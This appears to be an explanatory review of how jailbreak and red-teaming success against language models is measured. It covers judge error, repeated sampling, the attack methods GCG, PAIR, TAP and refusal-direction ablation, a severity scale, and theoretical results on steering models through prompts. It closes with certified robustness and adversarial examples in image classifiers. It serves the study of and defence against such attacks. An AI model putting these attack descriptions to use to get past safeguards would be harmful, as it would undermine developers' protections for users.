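According to Business Standard, Anthropic recommended in a November 2026 paper that evaluators fail a model if it responds inappropriately at any point in a simulated conversation. Longer conversations give the model more chances to fail under this rule, so failure rates are comparable only if the conversations are about equally long.

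### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft approach the problem through measurement theory from the social sciences. They compare it to a medical trial. If more patients survived two years on a new drug than survived three years on the old one, that would not show the new drug is better, because the two figures, though accurate, estimate different things.

In their account, an observed success rate estimates an underlying probability, α. This probability depends on the threat model, including how the goals are distributed and what the attacker may do, and on what counts as success. Comparing two rates is meaningful if two conditions hold. Comparing the underlying probabilities must bear on the claim at issue, which the researchers call *conceptual coherence*, and each observed rate must accurately measure its own α, which they call *measurement validity*.

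Someone comparing two models should use the same goals, budget, threat model, sampling settings and standard of success for both, so that only the model differs. When comparing two attacks, they should also keep the target the same.

Published comparisons often break the budget condition. In one case that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, the developers of an attack called Generation Exploitation reported that it succeeded on 89% of requests against a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for GCG. The attack leaves the request alone and varies the settings by which the target picks its words. For GCG, the developers had sampled one reply per request. For their own attack they had sampled eight replies at each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and used a classifier to choose the most promising one. If a request has only a 1% chance of success on each try, the chance of at least one success in 392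 tries is

1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%.

The gap between the two attacks might therefore come entirely from the number of replies. The researchers suggest that a fairer test would also count GCG as successful if any of 392 suffixes from its search worked.

Sampling settings matter for a related reason. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 49 replies per request at each setting. A single reply succeeded about 20% of the time at every setting except the highest temperatures. But the chance that at least one of the 49 succeeded rose with temperature, because randomness gave many requests a small chance of success where they had almost none before.

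Suppose, as an extreme example, that at one setting 20 requests in 100 always succeed and the rest never do, while at another setting every request succeeds one time in five. With one try per request, the success rate is about 20% at both settings. With 49 tries per request, counting a request as successful if any try works, the rate is still 20% at the first setting but almost 100% at the second.

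Chouldechova and colleagues then sent each of 160 requests 50 times to another Llama 2 model, using no jailbreak and a very high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. An earlier evaluation of 17 jailbreak methods, which allowed about 50 tries per request, reported success rates on this model of 88% for the best method and less than 60% for most of the others. The two experiments used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Even so, anyone who proposes a new attack and counts the best of many tries should first show that it beats repeating the request without a jailbreak.

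The same 160 requests show that a request chosen as an attack goal may not violate the policy it was meant to break. The evaluation's designers meant each one to break a provider's usage policy, but between 31% and 52% succeeded on the first try without an attack, depending on the model. One request asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests about political activities and judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, clearly would not in two, and was borderline in seven. The designers had reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented them as a failure of OpenAI's prohibition.

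### Repeating each attack

An attack that works on its first try may work every time or one time in fifty. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues, 2025) proposed sending each attack many times, each time in a fresh conversation, and recording the share of successes. This share estimates V(x), the probability that message x causes a violation, which the researchers call the attack's "discoverability".

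In one experiment, researchers had GPT-4o write 384 attacks on a simulated application and sent each one 50 times, for 19,200 messages in total. Most attacks rarely worked, but a smaller group worked fairly often. Sending each attack once would be expected to give the same average success rate, but repeating them also shows how much the rate varies between attacks. Two attack generators could both average 10%, one because every attack works one time in ten and the other because a tenth of its attacks always work. The second generator's reliable attacks are more useful to a criminal, and they also make it easier for a developer to confirm a fix.

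Freenor and colleagues then looked for pairs of attacks with similar wording but very different success rates, and asked a language model to work out why one attack in each pair succeeded more often. Its advice improved the attack generator more than advice based on single tries did, which suggests that the repeated measurements were informative. GPT-4o was the attacker, target and judge throughout, so other systems might behave differently.

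Repetition reduces the number of different attacks that can be tested, since the same budget would have covered 19,200 of them. It also leaves some uncertainty, because an attack that fails 50 times in a row could still have a success rate of nearly 6%, at 95% confidence. A sensible compromise would be to try many attacks once each, then repeat only those that succeed and a random sample of those that fail.

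### When the judge is wrong

A reply can comply with a request and still be useless. The shop's assistant, asked where else to buy a brake lever, might recommend a rival that closed years ago. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and Bowen, 2024) found that existing automatic judges significantly overstated jailbreak success compared with human judgement. The paper's explanation was that jailbreaks which get past a model's safety training also tend to make it less capable, so the model agrees to help and then helps badly. The paper's own judge, StrongREJECT, scores the quality of the answer as well as whether the model refused.

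The effect of such mistakes on a success rate is easy to calculate. Let t be the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the reported rate is

t · α + f · (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each. For the first system, the judge flags 76% of real failures and 16% of non-failures, so the reported failure rate averages 46%. For the second, it flags 90% of real failures and 30% of non-failures, so the reported rate averages 60%. The second system looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes about it, so using the same judge for both systems does not guarantee a fair comparison.

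False positives matter most when real successes are rare. With t at 90% and f at 5%, a system that truly fails 2% of the time will appear to fail 6.7% of the time, and nearly three-quarters of the recorded successes will be false. A tester who has estimated t and f from a hand-labelled sample can correct the figure by solving for α:

α = (reported rate − f) / (t − f).

The sample has to come from the same target and the same kind of attack. Chouldechova and colleagues cite one paper in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked more vulnerable than Claude Haiku under a rule-based judge (40% against 24%) and less vulnerable under a language-model judge (36% against 64%).

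*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, November 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers to see where judges' standards come from. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the rest took a definition from earlier work or left it to the judging model.

The researchers then held the replies fixed and varied the judge. They ran two attacks on two small open models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, using 520 harmful requests, which produced 2,080 replies. The attacks were GCG and refusal-direction ablation, which alters the model's internal processing to suppress refusals. Eight automatic judges assessed every reply: a check for refusal phrases, three trained classifiers and four sets of instructions for GPT-4o. The first author also labelled the 1,040 GCG replies by hand.

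The human annotator judged that GCG succeeded on 4.2% of requests against Llama 2 and 5.0% against Llama 3. The eight automatic judges gave rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. They all agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies, counting 918 as failures and 10 as successes. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 successes that the human annotator identified. High overall agreement between judges may therefore mean only that most replies are obvious refusals.

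Two classifiers disagreed about which model was safer. The HarmBench classifier flagged 4.4% of Llama 2's replies and 1.9% of Llama 3's, while OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 3.5% and 7.7%. The HarmBench classifier had missed many of Llama 3's replies to requests for misinformation. The moderation classifier had flagged 34 Llama 3 replies that the annotator did not count, and 32 of these appeared to be refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. It reads the reply without the request, so it can flag a refusal for mentioning a bomb. The difference between the models on the HarmBench classifier could be due to chance, given the number of comparisons.

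The scoring cutoff can matter as much as the choice of judge. One judge gave scores from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 and above as successes produced a success rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s, as some published work does, produced 1.3%. Larger differences held regardless of these choices. By every judge's scores, the success rate of refusal-direction ablation was 58 to 91 percentage points higher than that of GCG.

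Some of the disagreement between judges comes from different standards rather than errors. Wan and colleagues distinguish between judging whether the model did what the request asked and judging whether the result could cause harm. When Llama 3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates, two classifiers flagged it for violence, while two other judges treated it as parody. The human labels can't settle such cases because one person assigned them using one written standard, and the researchers treat them as a reference point rather than the truth. They recommend stating the standard, checking the judge against a small labelled sample and reporting results from more than one judge.

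Newer judges make fewer of these errors, but they still make some. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) tested six evaluation methods, all running on the same model, against human labels. Methods that broke the question into parts agreed better with the human labels than methods that asked for a single verdict, and StrongREJECT did consistently well. All six did worse on a dataset without refusals, where every reply at least appeared to engage with the request.

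### Re-judging attacks on two frontier models

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Nicola Franco at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence used a toolkit called HackAgent to run automated attacks on two of Anthropic's 2026 models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The attacks covered 7,826 harmful goals in ten categories, and the attacker saw only the targets' replies. A panel of models then re-judged the apparent successes.

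It used four families of attack. TAP and PAIR rewrite a prompt in response to refusals. A persuasion attack rewords the request once, for instance by appealing to authority. The fourth applies six fixed disguises, such as an encoding or a role-play wrapper. During the attacks, a fast scorer flagged possible successes. In the original June 2026 version, three models then judged each flagged reply, and a success needed two votes. In a later revision, Franco replaced the three judges with five models from different companies and required four votes.

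The table gives the share of attempts counted as successes at each stage. The flagged figures are calculated from the revision's counts and the proportion of flagged replies that were kept.

| Attack | Target | Attempts | Flagged by scorer | Three judges | Five judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | Opus 4.8 | 7,826 | 15.7% | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| TAP | Fable 5 | 7,826 | 8.4% | 6.1% | 5.0% |
| PAIR | Opus 4.8 | 4,346 | 49% | 8.0% | 7.7% |
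| PAIR | Fable 5 | 3,766 | 16% | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| Persuasion | Opus 4.8 | 7,826 | 5.4% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Persuasion | Fable 5 | 7,826 | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Fixed disguises | Opus 4.8 | 46,956 | not given | 0.18% | 0.17% |
| Fixed disguises | Fable 5 | 46,956 | not given | 0.04% | 0.04% |

Re-judging changed the results most for PAIR against Opus 4.8. The scorer had marked about half the attempts as successful, which made PAIR appear to be by far the strongest attack. After re-judging, PAIR was slightly weaker than TAP.

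The first panel's voting rule was less strict than it looked. One member had confirmed 99–100% of the flagged replies, so a success needed only one more vote. Qwen3.7 Max, the scorer that steered TAP, also sat on that panel and may have been the permissive member, although Franco does not say which member it was. The new judges also varied in strictness, confirming between 20% and 66.5% of flagged replies.

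An "attempt" also means different things in different rows. For TAP it is a whole search on one goal, and for PAIR it can include up to 96 messages. For the fixed disguises it is a single message, and each goal counts as six attempts. Even if the 85 successes that the first panel confirmed against Opus 4.8 all concerned different goals, the per-goal rate would be 1.1%, which is six times the figure in the table but still far below TAP's rate. Franco's main finding, that attacks which react to refusals do much better than fixed disguises, therefore does not depend on the counting rule. The comparison of the two models under PAIR is weaker, because those runs covered different parts of the goal list and a fault stopped the Fable 5 run early.

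The revision added a newer model, Fable 5.1, tested with TAP and persuasion only. When four of five judges had to agree, those two attacks combined succeeded 8.2% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 5.8% against Opus 4.8. When one judge was enough, the order reversed, and the rates were 9.9% for Fable 5.1 and 10.4% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 had the lowest rate under every voting rule. Franco also used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which breaks the condition of a fixed threat model, so he treats the size of the difference between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 as uncertain.

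Missing replies also complicate comparisons between models. In the pooled tests, Opus 4.8 returned some text for 91% of attempts and Fable 5 for only 56%. Among attempts that got a reply, TAP succeeded 10.1% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 9.7% against Fable 5, and Franco concludes that most of Fable 5's advantage against TAP came from declining to respond. The success rate over all attempts is still the better measure of what an attacker can achieve, because some of an attacker's attempts will get no reply. The two models also probably answered different prompts, which makes the comparison of answered attempts less fair than it looks.

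Franco read a sample of the successes that all five judges had confirmed. About a fifth of them opened with a refusal or an educational framing and then supplied what the attacker had asked for. A judge that read only the opening would have missed them. The panel received only the replies that the scorer had flagged, so the study probably missed some successes. Nobody has checked the panel's verdicts by hand on a large scale.

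### Grading how serious a jailbreak is

A success rate counts a rude joke and a working cyberattack equally. The severity of a jailbreak became a matter of government policy in June 2026. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, officials heard that researchers at Amazon and other companies had jailbroken Fable 5 and apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic withdrew it from the public. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow, but its severity remained in dispute. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common way to score such findings.

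Anthropic published a draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, when it restored access. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each step is meant to be several times more serious than the last. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different offensive tasks does it work on?
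- How little effort and skill does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker get hold of it?

The assessor adds up the scores to get a provisional level, then can use judgement to raise it, for example if no fix is likely soon, but not to lower it. If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, the level is zero regardless of the other answers. The score for the first question falls if only some of the jailbreak's outputs work and an expert has to pick them out. Anthropic calls the fourth question "discoverability", but Freenor and colleagues use that word for how often a known attack works.

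Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a software vulnerability. A jailbreak that got a model to find it in December 2021 would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Severity therefore depends on the date as well as the model, and a fall in a model's average severity might mean only that other tools had improved. The scores also depend on expert judgement, and Anthropic has an interest in how assessors grade jailbreaks of its own models. Independent assessors would need to score the same findings separately to establish whether a CJS-2 from one company means the same as a CJS-2 from another.

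## Mathematical results on steering a model through its input

Unlike a success rate, a theorem can cover attacks that nobody has tried, provided the model meets the theorem's assumptions. Some theorems about prompts come from control theory, the mathematics of driving a system to a chosen state. This work starts with the question of which outputs a prompt can produce.

### Which outputs a short prompt can reach

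An output is *reachable* if some permitted input makes the model produce it. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, made this precise for language models. Let x₀ be text that the person steering the model cannot change, and let u be a prompt of at most k tokens that they can choose. The reachable set is

Rₖ(x₀) = { y : some u with |u| ≤ k makes the model continue u + x₀ with y }.

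The model in this definition always writes its most likely next token, so each prompt has exactly one result. Nobody can list all of Rₖ(x₀) for a real model, so the researchers also defined a statistical measure. For a collection of fixed texts x₀, each paired with a target output, a model is *k-ε controllable* if a randomly drawn target has at most an ε chance of lying outside Rₖ(x₀).

They tested three open models, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, on Wikipedia extracts, with a single token as the target. They used GCG, the gradient method Zou and colleagues used for jailbreaks, to search for prompts of four to ten tokens.

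| Target token | Share reached with at most 10 prompt tokens |
|---|---|
| The token that really came next in the extract | Over 97% on all three models |
| One of the model's 75 most likely next tokens | At least 85% on all three models |
| A token drawn evenly from the model's whole ranking | 46% on Falcon-7b |

The real next token is often one the model already favours, which makes the 97% figure less impressive. The 46% figure is more relevant to attacks, since an attacker usually wants something the model is unlikely to write. Some tokens that Falcon-7b ranked as least likely became its first choice after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. Among the targets the search reached, a token's original rank made little difference to the length of prompt needed. A token's low probability in ordinary use was therefore poor protection against a prompt chosen to produce it.

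These percentages are lower bounds, because a better search might have reached more targets. To show that some outputs are out of reach, Bhargava and colleagues proved a theorem about self-attention, the part of the network where tokens exchange information. Suppose the layer reads only the fixed text, and let d be the size of the part of its output that points away from the desired result. If

d > k · γ,

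no prompt of k tokens can cancel that part, and the desired result is unreachable. The number γ depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and the size of the embeddings. The theorem covers one attention layer, while a language model stacks many of them with other components in between. Because γ also grows exponentially with the size of the weights, the limit may be too high to rule out much in practice.

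Single-token results do not show how far a prompt can steer a whole reply. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁸ prompts of ten tokens and 10⁹⁶ replies of twenty. Since each prompt produces one reply, ten-token prompts can reach at most about one in 10⁴⁸ of those replies. But an attacker seldom needs one particular reply. Any reply that names Northgate Bikes would be enough, and the experiments did not measure how often a short prompt can produce at least one reply from such a large set. The experiments also placed the prompt before the fixed text, whereas a customer of the bicycle shop writes after the developer's instructions.

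### Steering towards meanings and measured qualities

In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) consider whole sentences, limited to those that someone could have written on the internet. They define a meaning as a class of these sentences that a trained classifier treats as equivalent. They call a chatbot controllable if a user can almost certainly bring it to any such meaning in a finite number of turns.

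Their proof needs the strong condition that, whatever else the conversation contains, exactly one user input produces each possible reply. A user could then choose inputs one after another until the recent conversation read as desired. Soatto and colleagues postulate that well-trained models roughly meet this condition at the level of meanings, but they call the postulate the most fragile element of their analysis and considered the experiments needed to test it infeasibly large. The condition also comes close to assuming the conclusion, so the theorem adds little independent evidence that attackers can steer a chatbot wherever they want. Bhargava and colleagues object that the restriction to meaningful sentences leaves out unusual inputs, and some successful attacks use gibberish suffixes.

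Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, avoid such assumptions by sampling. A tester chooses a source of inputs, sorts the outputs into N categories and decides to ignore any category that arises with probability below p. If the tester draws at least

m = max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

inputs independently, then with probability at least 1 − δ the sample will include every category that matters. For the shop, the two categories are replies that name a rival and replies that do not. With p = 1% and δ = 5%, the formula gives 368 messages. If none of them produces a rival's name, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate for that source of messages is below 1%.

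The guarantee holds for any model, but Cheng and colleagues state that it does not carry over to inputs from another source, such as an attacker's search.

They also repeat the sampling from many opening conversations to find outcomes that a user can reach from nearly all of them. In one experiment, a simulated user asked three small models for a story with a given formality score between 0 and 1, then told the model how far off each attempt was. After five turns, none of the models could cover the full range if the first request contained no examples. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B could not.

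Covering the range of scores is easier than hitting a requested one. Without examples, even a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for scores picked at random. These prompts were plain requests, whereas Bhargava and colleagues searched for any tokens that worked. A model that responds poorly to requests could therefore still be easy to steer with an optimised prompt.

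### How evidence in a prompt can bring out rare behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked how much text it takes to bring out behaviour that training has made rare. Their main theorem rests on four premises:

- Every sentence has a score for the behaviour in question, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good).
- The model's distribution over text is a mixture, P = a · P_bad + (1 − a) · P_good, in which the weight a is small but greater than zero.
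- The bad component keeps behaving badly whatever prompt comes before it, with an average score no higher than some negative number γ.
- Text from the bad component stays recognisable. Each further sentence of it supplies, on average, more than β *nats* of evidence that the bad component is the writer. One nat multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.72.

The model's next sentence depends on the prompt, and the prompt changes the weights of the two components according to Bayes' rule:

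odds of the bad component after prompt s = a/(1 − a) × P_bad(s)/P_good(s).

Suppose a = 0.001 and each sentence supplies 0.5 nats. The odds start at 1 to 999, and each sentence multiplies them by e^0.5, or about 1.65. They become even after ln(999)/0.5 = 13.8 sentences, so the attacker needs about 14.

| Sentences in the prompt | Odds of the bad component | Its weight in the next reply |
|---|---|---|
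| 0 | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1 to 6.7 | 13% |
| 14 | 1.1 to 1 | 52% |
| 20 | 22 to 1 | 96% |

If further training made the bad component a thousand times rarer, the attacker would need only about 14 more sentences. This logarithm is the main reason the result is worrying for developers. In general, Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt of

(1/β) · (ln(1/a) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences brings the model's average score below γ + ε. In the example, with ε = 0.1, that is about 22 sentences.

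With some further assumptions, the argument also extends to common safeguards. If the developer places instructions before the conversation, the attacker needs a longer prompt, and the added length is roughly proportional to the length of the instructions. In a conversation, the model's well-behaved replies count as evidence for the good component, and the attacker has to outweigh them. If the developer generates n replies and shows the best one, the attacker needs ln(n)/β more sentences. In the example, that is between five and six more sentences for 16 replies.

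Wolf and colleagues tried the method on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They fine-tuned a copy to produce disagreeable text and fed that text to the original. By their estimates, about three sentences would be enough to change the model's behaviour, and it did change after a similar number. Across their experiments, β was between 5 and 20 nats per sentence, and ln(1/a) was between 18 and 30. The bad behaviour was far rarer than in the worked example, at less than one part in 60 million, but each sentence was also far stronger evidence.

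β was about five times smaller for a version of the model without safety training. The researchers conjecture that such training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

### Whether real models are mixtures of this kind

Any probability distribution can be split into two parts, so the mixture formula is almost no assumption by itself. The argument depends on the bad part staying both bad and recognisable, and a real model might meet neither condition.

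Suppose the shop's assistant names Northgate in one ordinary reply in a thousand but has learned to change the subject whenever a message discusses rival shops at length. If long text about rivals always makes the assistant more careful, that text does not bring out a persistently bad component. The theorem then gives no reason to expect longer text to work, though another kind of attack might.

The total evidence could also be limited. If the first sentence supplied 0.5 nats and each later sentence supplied half as much as the one before, the total would never exceed 1 nat. The weight of the bad component would rise from 0.1% to at most about 0.27%, however long the prompt became.

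Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot extract a model's true components, so they used a fine-tuned copy. Their experiment shows that a chat model can produce bad text after a run of it in the prompt. The mixture theory predicts this, but so would any theory in which models continue in the style of their input. The researchers report results for disagreeableness and hostility to immigration. Developers train models much harder against answering dangerous requests, so the third premise is more doubtful for those requests.

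### A guarantee against small changes

Mathematics can also help the defender. *Randomized smoothing*, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) analysed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turns an ordinary image classifier f into a classifier g whose answer small changes provably cannot alter. To classify an image x, g adds random noise to it many times and returns the class that f chooses most often:

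g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + η) = c),

where η is noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ at every pixel. Suppose f gives the top class with probability at least p_A, and every other class with probability at most p_B. Then g gives the same answer for every altered image x + δ with ‖δ‖ < R, where

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The size ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 90% and p_B = 10%, the *certified radius* R is 0.64. An attacker limited to a radius of 1.0 could turn one pixel from black to white, or change a thousand pixels by 8 steps each on the usual scale of 255.

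The proof works because a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds largely overlap. Cohen and colleagues worked out for which f a given change lowers the probability of the top class the most. With two classes, the boundary of this f is a flat surface at right angles to the change. Even then, the probability falls only to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), where Φ converts a position on the curve back into a probability. This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than R. They also proved that certifying a larger radius requires knowing more about f than these probabilities.

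A certificate covers every change within the radius, including those that a search for attacks could miss. It has a small chance of error because the program estimates p_A and p_B by sampling. It also covers only whether the answer changes, so a certified answer can still be wrong. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues got correct answers with a certified radius of 0.5 for 49% of images, using a classifier with an ordinary accuracy of 67%. At a radius of 3.0, this share was 12%, and the extra noise had reduced ordinary accuracy to 44%.

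The certified region is a ball around the image, and a rotated copy of the image can lie far outside it while looking much the same to a person. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), researchers have developed other kinds of noise to certify regions of other shapes, but they have also found negative results about smoothing.

The mismatch between distance and meaning is much worse for text. Soatto and colleagues point out that a point between two tokens is generally not a token, so a small amount of noise does not turn one message into a slightly different message. A program could instead delete or replace words at random and certify its answer against a fixed number of word changes. But adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning, while two sentences with the same meaning may have no tokens in common. A customer could seek the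 same information by asking "Who else sells this lever?" or "Where would your mechanic go if the stockroom were empty?", and a certificate covering three word changes to the first question would not cover the second. To certify a filter against every paraphrase, the developer would need an exact test of which messages mean the same thing. A trained classifier could only approximate this test, and an attacker could search for its mistakes.

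### Limits on filtering

A developer who cannot certify the model might put a filter in front of it. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that no efficient prompt filter can protect every possible model. The filters they consider run much faster than the model and cannot inspect its weights. They show that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there could be a model and a source of hostile prompts such that the hostile prompts make the model produce harmful output and no such filter can reliably tell them from the innocent ones.

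The proof assumes that *time-lock puzzles* exist. These are problems that are quick to create but take a long computation to solve. Cryptographers believe they exist but have not proved it. Roughly, a prompt can hold information that becomes readable only after more computation than the filter can perform. The theorem would not apply to a filter with as much computing power as the model. Ball and colleagues reply that such a filter could replace the model, and that someone would then have to check the filter.

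Their result on filtering outputs holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. They show that for any model there could be a second model with a similar running time, and a standard of harm, such that no efficient filter can distinguish the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's outputs. Neither the filter nor the model can consult the standard directly. They note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. A filter that blocks the word "Northgate" is one example. A filter for business plans that quietly disadvantage certain clients, an example from the paper, would be much harder to build.

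Ball and colleagues accept that the models in their proofs may behave in contrived ways, but they point out that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial before someone exploited them. The theorems rule out a universal guarantee from filters of the kinds they describe. The paper's conclusion that external filters cannot make AI safe is a stronger claim. The theorems do not show that a particular assistant, such as one used by a shop, has prompts its filter cannot detect.

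### Whether a steerable model must be open to attack

A model that responds closely to its users' messages may also be useful to attackers, but none of these theorems proves that it must be. With the filter for the word "Northgate", users can still get every other reply, so a system can be both steerable and safe if a program can recognise the forbidden outputs exactly. But most rules that developers care about concern meaning, for which no exact test exists.

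Wolf and colleagues' argument gives the best reason to expect a conflict for rules of that kind. In their account, hostile text shifts the model because the model uses its context as evidence about what should come next. The same mechanism produces a reply in Welsh when a customer writes a few sentences in Welsh. If a developer weakened it for every kind of context, the assistant would become harder to attack but also less useful. Training might still teach a model to follow some kinds of context and resist others, and the theorem does not rule this out for a model that does not meet its premises.

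The experiments also leave open whether the models that follow their users most accurately are the easiest to attack. Bhargava and colleagues measured how far an optimised prompt could steer a model, and Cheng and colleagues measured how well models followed ordinary requests, but they used different models and tasks. A direct test would measure both in the same models, with the same attack budget for each.

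## Experiments on image classifiers and Go programs

Theorems about steering a model don't explain why real models fail. Researchers can test explanations more easily on image classifiers and Go programs than on chatbots, because a photograph has an accepted label and a game has a winner. They change the training images, the network or the opponent, and measure how the failures change.

### Training on images with the wrong labels

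Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many adversarial examples come from patterns that help to identify an image but are so faint that a tiny change to the image can reverse them. Many researchers had previously treated adversarial examples as flaws in the classifier that better training would remove.

They define a *feature* f as any number calculated from an image x. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst change δ that the attacker may make:

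useful: average of y · f(x) > 0

robustly useful: average of [the smallest y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

Suppose ear shape scores +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, while a faint texture in the fur scores +0.05 for cats and −0.05 for dogs. An attacker who can move each score by 0.1 can flip the sign of the texture score but not the ear score. Both features identify every ordinary photograph correctly, so training for accuracy alone does not stop a classifier from relying on the texture.

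To find out whether such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues ran this experiment:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.
2. They picked a different class for each training image and altered the image slightly, until the classifier assigned it to that class.
3. They relabelled the image with the new class. A person would still see a dog, but the label might now be "cat".
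4. They trained a new classifier on the altered images and their new labels, then tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

They chose the new classes at random or by a fixed rule, such as relabelling every dog as a cat. They also repeated the experiment on a restricted version of ImageNet. The table shows accuracy on ordinary photographs.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
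|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, relabelled at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, relabelled by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The result from the fixed rule is stronger evidence, because that rule makes the visible content of each image misleading. A new classifier could learn that dog-shaped ears mean "cat", but it would then get ordinary dogs wrong. To score 43.7%, it must have learned from the alterations, because nothing else in the altered images could have helped it recognize real cats. The alterations therefore contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs.

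The random version is less clear-cut. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) showed that faint traces of robust features could account for at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that this was one of their main reasons for including the fixed rule. A small change cannot reverse a robust feature, so under that rule the robust features still indicate the wrong class.

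Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the fragile patterns by building a training set whose images kept only the features used by a classifier trained to resist attacks. Ordinary training on these images produced a classifier that did well both on ordinary photographs and under attack. When they built the images from an ordinary classifier's features instead, the resulting classifier had almost no robustness. Because the training method was the same, the difference is good causal evidence that the data contribute to the weakness.

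The theory also explains transfer. Two classifiers trained on similar photographs will probably learn some of the same fragile patterns, so an image altered to reverse those patterns should fool both. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. Attacks developed on the original classifier most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those images. Five designs are a small sample, but the result matches the theory's prediction.

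### Attacks that contain no useful pattern

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, set out to make adversarial examples that the theory could not explain. The standard attack, *projected gradient descent* (PGD), takes repeated small steps that make the target class look more likely, while keeping the total change within a limit. Nakkiran added a second aim. As well as fooling one classifier, each altered image had to leave ten others, trained separately on the same task, with the correct answer:

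minimise (loss of the attacked classifier on the wrong class) + (average loss of the ten others on the true class).

This should steer the search away from patterns that classifiers share. Nakkiran then tried the images on a newly trained classifier and also repeated the relabelling experiment with a fixed rule.

| Limit on the change | Attack | Fools the attacked classifier | Fools a new classifier | Accuracy after training on relabelled images |
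|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per pixel | PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Per pixel | Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Whole image | PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |
| Whole image | Nakkiran's | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

The new attack worked almost every time on its intended target and almost never on anything else. Classifiers trained on its relabelled images scored below the 10% expected from guessing because they had learned the misleading visible content. Such an attack seems to exploit an accidental feature of one network that has no connection to real cats or dogs.

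Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile patterns to exploit. The images were plain black or white squares with a little noise, and 10% had the wrong label. A simple rule could classify them correctly even if an attacker changed every pixel by 0.9, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. But after a large network had learned 10,000 examples almost perfectly, including the wrongly labelled ones, a change of 0.01 was enough to flip its answer on nearly every test image. The network was robust after its first pass through the data and lost its robustness as it memorised the wrong labels.

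Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results. They replied that they had meant to show only that fixing a classifier's bugs would not eliminate all adversarial examples, not that every adversarial example comes from a useful feature. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's attacks did not transfer and that a new classifier learned nothing useful from them, which fits their view that transfer depends on shared patterns.

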